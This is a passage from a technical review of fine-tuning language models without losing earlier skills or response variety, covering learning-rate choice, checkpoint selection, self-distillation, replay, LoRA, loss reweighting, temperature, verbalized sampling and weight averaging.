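There is some evidence that training narrows the range of strategies a model uses. On 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy missing from the starting model's 16 samples for the same question, so training also made some rare strategies more common.

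### Compatible explanations and tests between them

Most of these explanations can be true together. On-policy training usually keeps the KL divergence small, and a teacher very unlike the student is likely to increase it. Learning a teacher's fixed wording or strategy on one task could be what changes the student's behavior on another. The ParityMNIST experiment with chosen labels fits both the distance and the style explanations, because those labels were close to the starting network's outputs and added no new preference among correct answers.

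To test these explanations, a developer could train one model on a single wording of each answer and another on varied wordings, and stop both at the same KL divergence on the new task. If that divergence determines forgetting, both models should forget the same amount. If style drift is responsible, the model trained on a single wording should forget more, especially on old prompts that resemble the new ones in topic.

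The two models also differ in what happens with longer training. In the two-mode analysis, SFT on new data keeps reducing the share of old behavior, while in the linear classifier the errors from style drift eventually disappear. The earlier run, in which instruction following fell from 0.78 to 0.34 over eight epochs, looks more like the two-mode prediction, although a large neural network need not behave like either model.

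The low-learning-rate SFT results of Joshi and colleagues count against the idea that a model must train on its own responses to keep its skills. If the distance explanation is right, those runs also ended with a small KL divergence from the starting model. For training on a series of very different tasks, the bound from Luo and colleagues suggests measuring that divergence on old prompts, since it can be small on new prompts and large on old ones.

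Having Gemma and Qwen students both learn from a Gemma teacher would test whether it matters that the teacher matches the student. If it does, the Gemma student should lose less of its other skills than before, and the Qwen student should lose more. If Gemma lost more only because it had already been through instruction tuning, it should still lose more than Qwen.

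## Keeping general capability during training

The easiest way to limit forgetting is to change the training settings, which requires no new data. If that isn't enough, a developer can mix in data from earlier training, update fewer of the model's weights, or reduce how much the loss counts tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Most studies of these methods report test scores but not the variety of the model's responses.

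### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools, varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples each update averages over) but always training for two epochs. The table shows accuracy on the new task, the average score on six tests of earlier skills, and the individual scores on two of those tests.

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Earlier skills | IFEval | HumanEval |
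|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 64.02 |
| Aggressive SFT | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 47.36 |
| Gentler SFT | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 61.18 |

Gentler SFT scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than the aggressive run, but kept 9.27 points more on the earlier skills (before rounding). The tool test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question. A developer who looked only at the tool score would have chosen the aggressive run, which lost 33 points on following instructions.

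Gains on the new task sometimes come with larger losses on other tasks. The next table shows the same comparison for two Llama models and adds reinforcement learning (GRPO). Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five other tasks.

| Model and new task | Aggressive SFT | Gentler SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.34, −33.00 | +12.13, +0.55 | +11.95, −1.22 |
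| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.56, −25.92 | +18.16, −1.60 | +21.39, −1.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.32, −24.00 | +6.23, −2.72 | +8.65, −0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.25, −20.77 | +24.61, −3.88 | +21.60, −0.26 |

On MMLU, gentler SFT was better in both respects. But on IFEval, it reduced the larger model's gain by 4.4 points and the smaller model's by 1.6 points.

A low learning rate also takes longer. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of updates needed to reach the same loss and brought no further benefit. The extra time matters little for a small set. With 3,000 examples, two epochs take 375 updates at a batch size of 16 and 94 at a batch size of 64. Smaller batches give more updates, which may be why Joshi and colleagues found that, at learning rates too low to cause severe forgetting,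 they generally taught the new task as well as large batches or better. A third epoch at a low rate helped a little, but less than a higher rate did.

Forgetting did not show up in the training statistics. The distance the weights had moved and the loss on the new task were similar in runs with and without catastrophic forgetting, so the developer has to test earlier skills directly. Those tests should include free-form writing, because at the highest learning rate, scores on programming, mathematics, instruction following and safety fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by only 3 to 8.

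Joshi and colleagues did not measure variety. Smaller updates should leave a model closer to its original range of answers, but even small updates on a narrow set of responses push it towards that set.

### Two rules for choosing a checkpoint

Joshi and colleagues propose two selection rules based on the learning and retention deltas, which are the changes in accuracy on the new task and on earlier skills. One picks the checkpoint with the largest sum,

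learning delta + retention delta.

The other sets a forgetting budget, a limit on the loss of earlier skills, and picks the checkpoint with the largest learning delta among those within the limit. For example, a run might produce these four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Learning delta | Retention delta | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | +12 | −1.8 | 10.2 |
| 3 | +18 | −4.0 | 14.0 |
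| 4 | +19 | −12.0 | 7.0 |

Checkpoint 3 has the largest sum. If we allow a loss of at most 2 points, only checkpoints 1 and 2 qualify, and checkpoint 2 has the larger gain. If we looked only at the new task, we would choose checkpoint 4, which gains one point more than checkpoint 3 but loses eight more.

Adding the new-task score to the average score on earlier skills gives the two equal weight, and the average can hide a large loss in one skill. A budget that limits how much earlier skills may decline suits a model whose users already depend on them, and the developer can set a separate limit for each skill.

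Testing every skill at every setting takes a lot of work, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a smaller group of tests. On the chemistry task, they found sets of three tests that led to the same choice of settings as all nine categories. They kept the set made up of MMLU, the MATH problems and a test of refusing harmful requests. These three tests also led to the same settings as the full suite on tool use and legal questions.

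A binary search over learning rates also reduces the number of training runs. It starts in the middle of the range with the smallest batch size. If scores on earlier skills fall by more than 2 points, the developer tries a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. One run with a larger batch then checks whether the sum improves. The whole procedure took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but for the legal questions its settings were 2.72 points worse than the best.

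### What self-distillation still offers

The low-forgetting SFT runs bear on the claim that a model must train on its own responses to keep its skills. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, designed a method around that claim for developers who have example responses but no reward. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) uses the same model as both student and teacher:

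1. The student writes a response to the prompt alone.
2. The teacher sees the prompt together with the preferred response, and calculates its own next-token probabilities at each point of the student's response.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a moving average.

Suppose the preferred response to the joke request is a pun (A). SFT pushes the probability of puns towards 1. A teacher with a pun in its context might assign probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 to the four kinds of joke. If the teacher stayed fixed, the student would settle at 2.4 effective modes, compared with 1 under SFT.

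The method depends on the model performing better when given an example. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the training problems without an example and all of them with the matching example. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, versus 1.26 for a model after SFT.

Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with SDFT under both selection rules. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percentage points. The legal questions come from the US bar exam.

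| New task | Method | Largest sum: gain, loss | Gain within a 2-point budget | Gain within a 3-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6, 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0, 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5, 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5, 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3, 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7, 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

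The methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. SFT uses no responses from the model itself, so the model could learn those tasks with little forgetting without on-policy data. Much of the gap between SFT and on-policy training in earlier experiments came from the SFT settings used. On-policy data can still help, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama model forgot less with GRPO than with gentler SFT on both tasks.

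SDFT keeps two advantages over SFT. It did clearly better on the bar exam, where SFT could not learn much without forgetting. It also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became catastrophic, so a poor choice does less harm. Retention still has to count when choosing SDFT's settings. On the bar exam, choosing them by the new task alone gained 0.1 points on that task but lost 3.1 more points on earlier skills. *Learning without Overwriting*, a 2026 theory paper, finds little difference between the two methods in learning a single task, which also supports the view that they differ in retention.

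SDFT has to generate responses during training. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time, while Joshi and colleagues estimate 1.9 times for training. SDFT also works less well with small models, which learn too little from examples in the prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but led by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. The student sometimes copies phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, which was given a text the student can't see. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixes this.

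SDFT can also preserve most of a model's response length. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that left out the reasoning. SFT cut the model's average response length from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

The evidence on variety is indirect. SDFT had a higher pass@k than both the starting model and SFT for every k up to 128, which Shenfeld and colleagues take as a sign of more diverse responses. This result rules out a gain confined to the first try, but pass@k doesn't measure how many different methods the model still used after training.

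### Mixing in earlier data

Replay means including text from earlier training in the fine-tuning mix, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much is enough. They fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, with between 0% and 5% of pretraining text in the mix. Forgetting was the rise in loss on pretraining text, and this formula predicted the loss after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

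loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ( (1 + B × p) × N )^α + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text (β is not a penalty strength here). More fine-tuning data increases forgetting because training takes longer to reach its best point. Replay acts like adding parameters, and B measures the strength of this effect.

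Suppose a developer fine-tunes the smallest model on 3,000 responses of 300 tokens each, or 900,000 tokens in all. The fitted constants give these values for the middle term.

| Fine-tuning text | No replay | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 0.377 | 0.068 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Program code | 0.178 | 0.102 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| Wikipedia | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

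A rise of 0.377 in loss makes the typical token of pretraining text about a third less likely. A 1% share of replayed pretraining text removes 96% of this term for mathematics, 82% for code and 51% for Wikipedia, which is closest to the pretraining text and causes the least forgetting without replay. With the 1.27-billion-parameter model, the mathematics figures would be about 13 times smaller. The constant E, about 0.05, remains regardless of the share replayed. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining.

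Their rule of thumb is that 1% replay is enough, but a short run should probably use more. At 1%, two epochs over 900,000 tokens need only about 18,000 tokens of replay, as much text as 60 responses. When the researchers repeated a small pool of pretraining text many times, the model overfitted to that too. Using 10% replay adds about 11% to the number of updates and allows much more varied text. The formula describes loss on web text in small models, so it doesn't guarantee that a chat model will keep its score on a programming test.

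Replay can even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens from a target domain. Mixing in the best share of general text worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning on up to 1.87 times as much target data. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, replaying public instruction data in place of the model's original training data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%.

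The choice of loss on the replayed text also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues compared the ordinary next-token loss with a forward KL penalty, which keeps the model's next-token probabilities on that text close to the reference model's. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The original pretraining data isn't public, so they replayed either another model's data or text that the model itself generated from only the marker that begins a document. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either source. The next-token loss on the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay.

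One likely reason is that this loss pushes up the probability of every replayed token, even if the model has forgotten nothing. These pushes cancel on average when the tokens are sampled from the model itself, but not when they come from another source, so the model learns that source's habits. The KL penalty has no gradient until the model's probabilities have changed. It is also computed on old text, unlike the usual penalty in reinforcement learning.

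Computing the penalty requires the reference model's probabilities as well as the text. The penalty also can't add capacity to a model that has none left. After Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with less pretraining could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

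None of these three studies measured the variety of responses. Replay protects what the replayed text contains, so replaying general web text may preserve a model's knowledge while its jokes still become less varied. A KL penalty on open-ended prompts, with several different answers to each, would protect variety more directly, but it is untested.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA changes each original matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Training so few weights saves memory, and the developer can remove the adapter to get the original model back.

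The evidence is mixed on whether training fewer weights reduces forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA at rank 16 learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. At rank 256, it learned as much as the other methods tested and still forgot less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA again forgot less, except at high learning rates, where it could forget more. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. An adapter therefore needs its own learning-rate search, and saving memory is a better reason to use one than reducing forgetting.

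*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* tested the effect on variety directly by counting the different programs among 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem. Fully fine-tuned models produced fewer different programs than the base model, and LoRA models fell in between, for both correct and incorrect programs. The count is a rough measure because it treats any difference in formatting as a new program. The models that Klypa and Cherednichenko trained with LoRA still lost variety, so LoRA doesn't prevent the loss.

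### Giving less weight to surprising tokens

Human-written responses contain words that a model would rarely choose, and each produces a large update. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) left such tokens out of the loss. They masked every token to which the starting model gave a probability below 0.4, which is a perplexity (1 divided by the probability) above 2.5. This removed 20% to 24% of the tokens.

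They compared masking with ordinary SFT and with training on self-generated data. To produce that data, the model wrote up to 32 answers per problem and a filter removed the wrong ones. The table shows the relative change in percent on the trained task, then the average on other tasks. MBPP is the set of Python problems.

| Model and training set | Ordinary SFT | Self-generated data | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
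| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −21.8, −38.2 | +5.7, −8.1 | 0.0, +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −22.8, −36.7 | +9.1, −1.7 | +7.8, −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −2.2, −34.7 | +1.6, +3.1 | +3.2, −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −17.8, −14.1 | +9.6, +0.3 | +6.4, −0.3 |

Preparing the masks took 4 to 8 minutes of GPU time, while generating and filtering answers took 12 hours to more than two days. However, ordinary SFT made the models worse even at the task they were trained on, so a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the damage. All these runs used LoRA, which is further evidence that adapters alone don't prevent forgetting.

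Masking could reduce variety. If each kind of joke were a single token, a pun with probability 0.4 would have a perplexity of exactly 2.5 and stay in the loss. The other kinds have perplexities of 3.3, 5 and 10, so masking would remove them. A training set with all four kinds of joke would then teach only puns. Wu and colleagues' main results are accuracy scores, which don't measure variety.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, use a finer test. A token can be improbable because the model is unsure, or because it strongly expects something else. They call the latter a confident conflict, and found that masking such tokens nearly eliminated forgetting. But masking the least uncertain 15% of tokens lowered the mathematics score to 65.6, against 69.3 for their own method (EAFT), which multiplies each token's loss by

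entropy of the 20 most likely tokens / ln 20.

Suppose the target token has a probability of 0.05. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, the target's weight is 1 and it counts in full. If the model instead gives another token 0.90 and a third 0.05, the target's weight is 0.13. Perplexity masking would drop the target in both cases. The table shows the average on the new task, then on three general tests.

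| Model and training task | Before | SFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68.3, 81.1 | 69.4, 76.5 | 69.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 43.8, 84.8 | 66.5, 81.6 | 65.5, 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5, 76.6 | 40.1, 70.6 | 39.4, 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6, 86.1 | 73.6, 81.3 | 73.7, 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, tool use | 60.5, 81.1 | 61.4, 74.8 | 60.8, 77.5 |

EAFT reduced forgetting in every case and added almost no computation. The strongest evidence comes from the 32-billion-parameter model. With EAFT, it gained over 20 points in mathematics and lost about a third as much general skill as it did with SFT. In three of the five rows, SFT gained about a point or less, so there was little new skill to lose. On tool use, EAFT kept only a third of SFT's small gain.

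EAFT is unsuitable when training has to correct a confident error, because Diao and colleagues designed it to resist that kind of update. It would also resist restoring lost variety. For a model that tells puns 97% of the time, with the rest split equally, the weight is 0.06, so examples of other jokes would hardly change the model. For the original joke model, the weight is 0.43 whichever joke is the target, so EAFT doesn't favor common jokes as perplexity masking does. The experiments measured accuracy, so both effects on variety are predictions from the formula.

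A related option adds a penalty on the model's internal activity. Nam, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, take one step that deliberately worsens a copy of the model, then train the model so that the copy's internal representations stay close to the original's. In a test with about 3,000 instructions, SFT lowered the mathematics average of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.5 to 56.6, while the new method left it at 60.3 and GEM, the loss designed to preserve variety, left it at 59.0. The penalty requires an extra gradient calculation, and the comparison measured test scores but not variety.

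### Rebuilding lost instruction data

Companies that release a chat model rarely release its instruction data, and text sampled from a bare document marker looks like web pages. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ding and Wang, 2025) recovers data closer to the original instructions by giving Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continued with an instruction of the kind it had seen in training, and Ding and Wang repeated this 100,000 times. Three models then each wrote three responses to every instruction and scored all nine, and the highest-scoring response went into the dataset.

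The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general data. Its average score on four general tests was 39.00 before training and 39.21 after training with the rebuilt data. With eight public instruction sets, the averages ranged from 35.91 to 38.81. A version that used one unfiltered response from the model itself needed much less computation and also averaged 38.81.

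These differences are small, and they come from one model. The learning rate was 0.000001, a tenth of the one in the gentler tool-use run. The comparison has no run on medical data alone, so it doesn't show how much the model would have forgotten without general data. The poor result for some public sets still fits the finding that unfamiliar text can make replay harmful.

Ding and Wang used accuracy tests here too. Keeping only the best of nine responses could reduce variety, as could any best-of-n selection.

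### A procedure for a few thousand responses

The following procedure is for SFT on about 3,000 preferred responses. Its limits are starting values for the developer to adjust, since no experiment has shown that they work for every use.

1. Set aside 10% of the prompts. Measure the reference model on the new task, on at least one multiple-choice test, one free-form test and one safety test, and on 100 open-ended prompts with ten samples each. Record the lengths too.
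2. Write down the limits before training. For example, earlier skills may fall by 2 points on average and 5 in any one test, and the effective number of modes among good answers may fall by 20%.
3. Train for up to two epochs with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00003, and save a checkpoint every half epoch. If the final checkpoint breaks a skill limit, try 0.00001 next, and otherwise 0.00005. Continue the binary search for one more run.
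4. Stop a run early if the held-out loss rises at two checkpoints in a row, or if a skill or the variety measure falls past its limit by more than the noise in the test.
5. Discard every checkpoint that breaks a limit, and choose the one with the largest gain on the new task from the rest. If two are within a standard error of each other, take the earlier or gentler one.
6. If skills fall too far before the model has learned enough, add 5% to 10% of replay, preferably with a KL penalty, and repeat the best two runs. If that fails, try EAFT or SDFT, one at a time, and compare each with the best SFT run.
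7. If skills hold but variety falls too far, add different good responses to the same prompts. More replay of general text is unlikely to help.
8. Stop when a checkpoint meets the target within all limits, or when two changes in a row bring no gain larger than the noise. Then test the chosen checkpoint once on questions that played no part in the selection.

The same limits apply to DPO, and the developer filters pairs by length difference and reference margin before changing the loss. If no checkpoint passes, the developer can keep the reference model or try to repair the best candidate, for instance by averaging its weights with the reference model's.

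## Recovering variety and skills after training

When a fine-tuned model no longer gives some kinds of answer, or fails tasks it used to pass, the behavior may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but hard to elicit. This difference largely determines how much work the problem takes to fix. A new prompt may bring back behavior that is hard to elicit, but a developer may have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint to replace behavior that is gone.

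### Testing whether the behavior is gone

The easiest way to test whether a fine-tuned model can still produce varied responses is to change the prompt. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that a prompt imitating a Python session made text-davinci-002's random numbers varied again, so its weights could still produce them. If a prompt doesn't restore variety, that is much weaker evidence that the model has lost it, because another wording might have worked.

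A short training run is a stronger test of whether a skill survived fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning cut a model's score on programming problems from 60% to 20%, and a few hundred updates on ordinary prose bring it back to 55%. The prose contains no programs, so most of the skill must have survived. If the run included programs, the developer would also have to run the same training on a model that never had the skill, to see how much of the gain is new learning.

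A developer can also mix the fine-tuned weights with the starting weights. Recovering a skill this way is weaker evidence that it survived fine-tuning, because the starting weights already contain the old behavior. A successful mix does show that one set of weights can support both the old behavior and the new.

### What a higher temperature restores

A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so at T = 2, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1.

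Adding nonsense answers to the joke example shows the limits of this. Suppose the vocabulary contains 10,000 tokens that would start a nonsense answer, each with a probability of one in 100 million. In a mildly narrowed model, the four kinds of joke have probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. In a collapsed model, puns have almost all the probability and the other three kinds have one in a million each.

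| Temperature | Mild: puns | Other jokes | Nonsense | Collapsed: puns | Other jokes | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 42% | 3% | 96% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 2 | 31% | 32% | 37% | 50% | 0.15% | 50% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the mildly narrowed model produces a larger share of other jokes. At 2, that share falls again because nonsense makes up over a third of the output. The collapsed model produces almost no other jokes at any of these temperatures. Each lost joke is a hundred times as likely as any single nonsense token, but there are 10,000 nonsense tokens, and a higher temperature makes all of them more likely.

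Long answers make the problem worse, because the program draws every token at the raised temperature. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being unacceptable, only 37% of 200-token answers contain no unacceptable tokens.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, tested this by measuring precision, the share of a model's outputs that are acceptable, and recall, the share of all acceptable outputs that the model covers. For programming problems, they used pass@1 as precision and the rise from pass@1 to pass@100 as recall. Lowering the temperature raised precision in all but one case and always reduced recall. On stories and programming problems, raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all before reducing it.

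They also estimated how many tokens are acceptable at a typical position. In a strong model, 90% of the probability fell on 3.9% of the vocabulary for stories and 0.03% for programs, so a flatter distribution can let in far more bad tokens than good ones.

Changing the training loss can make temperature more useful. Verine and colleagues tried a loss that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. On a set of Python mathematics problems, a small model trained with the ordinary loss reached its highest recall, 0.47, at a temperature of 1.6, with a precision of 0.20. With the new loss, the model reached a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.21 at a temperature of 1. Losses of this kind were sometimes less stable in training.

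Better sampling rules might also recover answers that temperature misses. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on school mathematics problems. With the usual rules for excluding unlikely tokens, the model's best pass@4 was 0.67. They estimated that it would be 0.83 if the four guesses were the model's four most likely different final answers. The model's most likely answers therefore included many correct ones that the usual rules missed, although finding its most likely answers takes many samples.

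### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead of the sampling settings. The prompt asks the model to draw, say, five responses from the full range of possible ones and give the probability of each. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, and lowering that threshold increases variety.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, whose work on typicality bias appeared earlier, proposed the method. They argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so "Tell me a joke" produces one typical joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities produces a set that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining data. The method does not guarantee variety across separate requests, however, because a model could give the same list of a pun, a knock-knock joke, an anecdote and an absurd one-liner every time.

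The method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found no clear benefit from the probabilities. It tested simple questions with many answers, allowing up to 100 answers. A plain request for all of them reached 92.4% coverage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 89.3% and 77.6%. Much of that difference came from putting the verbalized-sampling prompt in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's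 request. The plain request reached only 83.0% and 76.3% when it was put there too.

The best evidence that a model can still produce varied responses after fine-tuning comes from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model's variety score on poems was 45.4%. With one poem per request, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% at every stage, about two-thirds of the base model's score. Fine-tuning may have removed the remaining third, or a different prompt may recover it.

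Smaller models benefit less. The gains in variety were 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Quality also fell more in the smaller models. Asking the model to reason first, or to add more responses over several turns, avoided the drop and even improved quality in the larger models. Very long lists also reduce quality. The model has to generate five responses even when the user wants only one.

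Verbalized sampling can also produce training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the results. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

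Another approach is to train the model so that a user can steer it towards different correct modes when sampling. In *PRISM* (2026), this preserved variety during later reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming.

### Pseudo and actual forgetting

In the best-known test of retraining to recover skills, *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the Alpaca instructions for ten epochs. They then trained the models for one more epoch on about 40,000 web passages, chosen because the original model predicted them well and had probably been trained on similar text. This was meant to restore the models' familiarity with ordinary text without teaching them new facts.

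After a few epochs of fine-tuning, scores on ARC and MMLU had mostly fallen, but extra training on the web text brought them back to the base model's level or above. The researchers call this pseudo forgetting, because the model had kept its knowledge and only shifted to a different style of text. After longer fine-tuning, scores stayed below the base model's even with the extra training, and they call this actual forgetting. Actual forgetting began after about four epochs in the 7-billion-parameter model and two in the 13-billion-parameter one.

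The web text restored the models' ability to predict ordinary prose in both stages, so loss of that ability cannot explain the later drop. Zhang, Cao and colleagues suspect overconfidence and memorized training examples. But the differences were only a few percentage points, and training on web text for more than one epoch might have restored more. Two models are also too few to establish that larger ones forget sooner.

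Later work supports the distinction but doesn't confirm when each stage begins. In the artificial-grammar study described earlier, a model also stopped using rules well before it lost them. The low-learning-rate runs by Joshi and colleagues suggest that the number of epochs is a poor guide on its own, because step size matters so much. A developer should run the retraining test on their own model rather than assume that two or four epochs is safe.

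### Averaging with earlier weights

Weight averaging combines two checkpoints of the same model, one weight at a time:

w_mix = (1 − α) × w_start + α × w_tuned.

If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.25. The calculation takes minutes and needs no training data, and the resulting model needs no extra compute to run. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) used this method on image models and recommends α = 0.5 when nothing else is known about the task. In its tests, the best α beat 0.5 by at most 0.4 percentage points.

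If the logits changed in proportion to the weights, the probability of each response in the mix would be proportional to p_start^(1 − α) × p_tuned^α. The table uses this formula to roughly estimate the trade-off when the original joke model is mixed with the version that tells puns 97% of the time. The four kinds of joke are again rated 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| α | A | B | C | D | Effective modes | Mean rating |
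|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.18 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 3.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 3.86 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 3.94 |

Mixing produces less nonsense here than raising the temperature. Both models give the nonsense tokens a tiny probability, so every mix does too, at about 0.01% in total. Raising the fine-tuned model's temperature to 2 would give 1.65 effective modes among the jokes, but 44% of the output would be nonsense.

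In this example, any gain in variety lowers the mean rating, but real mixes can avoid this trade-off. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on mathematics solutions for up to ten epochs. As in the earlier SFT runs, pass@k began to fall while pass@1 was still rising. When they mixed the first and last checkpoints, some intermediate values of α gave a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the first. An equal mix worked well on every dataset they tried.

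Their earlier checkpoint had been through one epoch of SFT, so these results do not show what mixing with the original weights would do. The researchers chose a checkpoint that had learned the task format but whose outputs had not yet narrowed much. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and more general reasoning data, they used the checkpoint from the third of five epochs, and both measures again improved.

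Dang and colleagues explain the result with an upper limit on average pass@k:

1 − ( (mean error)² + variance )^(k/2),

where the error on a problem is the chance that one try fails, and the variance measures how much success rates differ between problems. Take the earlier pair of models that each had a pass@1 of 0.5. The one that solves every problem half the time has zero variance and a limit of 0.999 at k = 10. The one that always solves the same half has a variance of 0.25 and a limit of 0.969, although its true pass@10 is only 0.5. A higher temperature reduced the variance but increased the mean error. Averaging reduced both.

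For chat models, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compared many remedies and found averaging particularly effective at trading reward against forgetting. It then gave each group of layers its own α, chosen to maximize reward at the same overall level of forgetting. This improved the trade-off further in models such as OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. A single α is still the sensible place to start, since choosing separate values requires a search and a reward model.

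These experiments measured reward, test scores and performance over repeated attempts at math problems. Averaging may or may not restore variety in plots or stances, so a developer has to measure that variety directly.

### Giving the fine-tuned answer to the original model

A developer can also use the fine-tuned model together with its parent, the model from which fine-tuning started, without changing either. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied 19 models fine-tuned for mathematics, programming or estimating the nutrients in a meal. Plain SFT had lowered these models' general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points compared with their parents.

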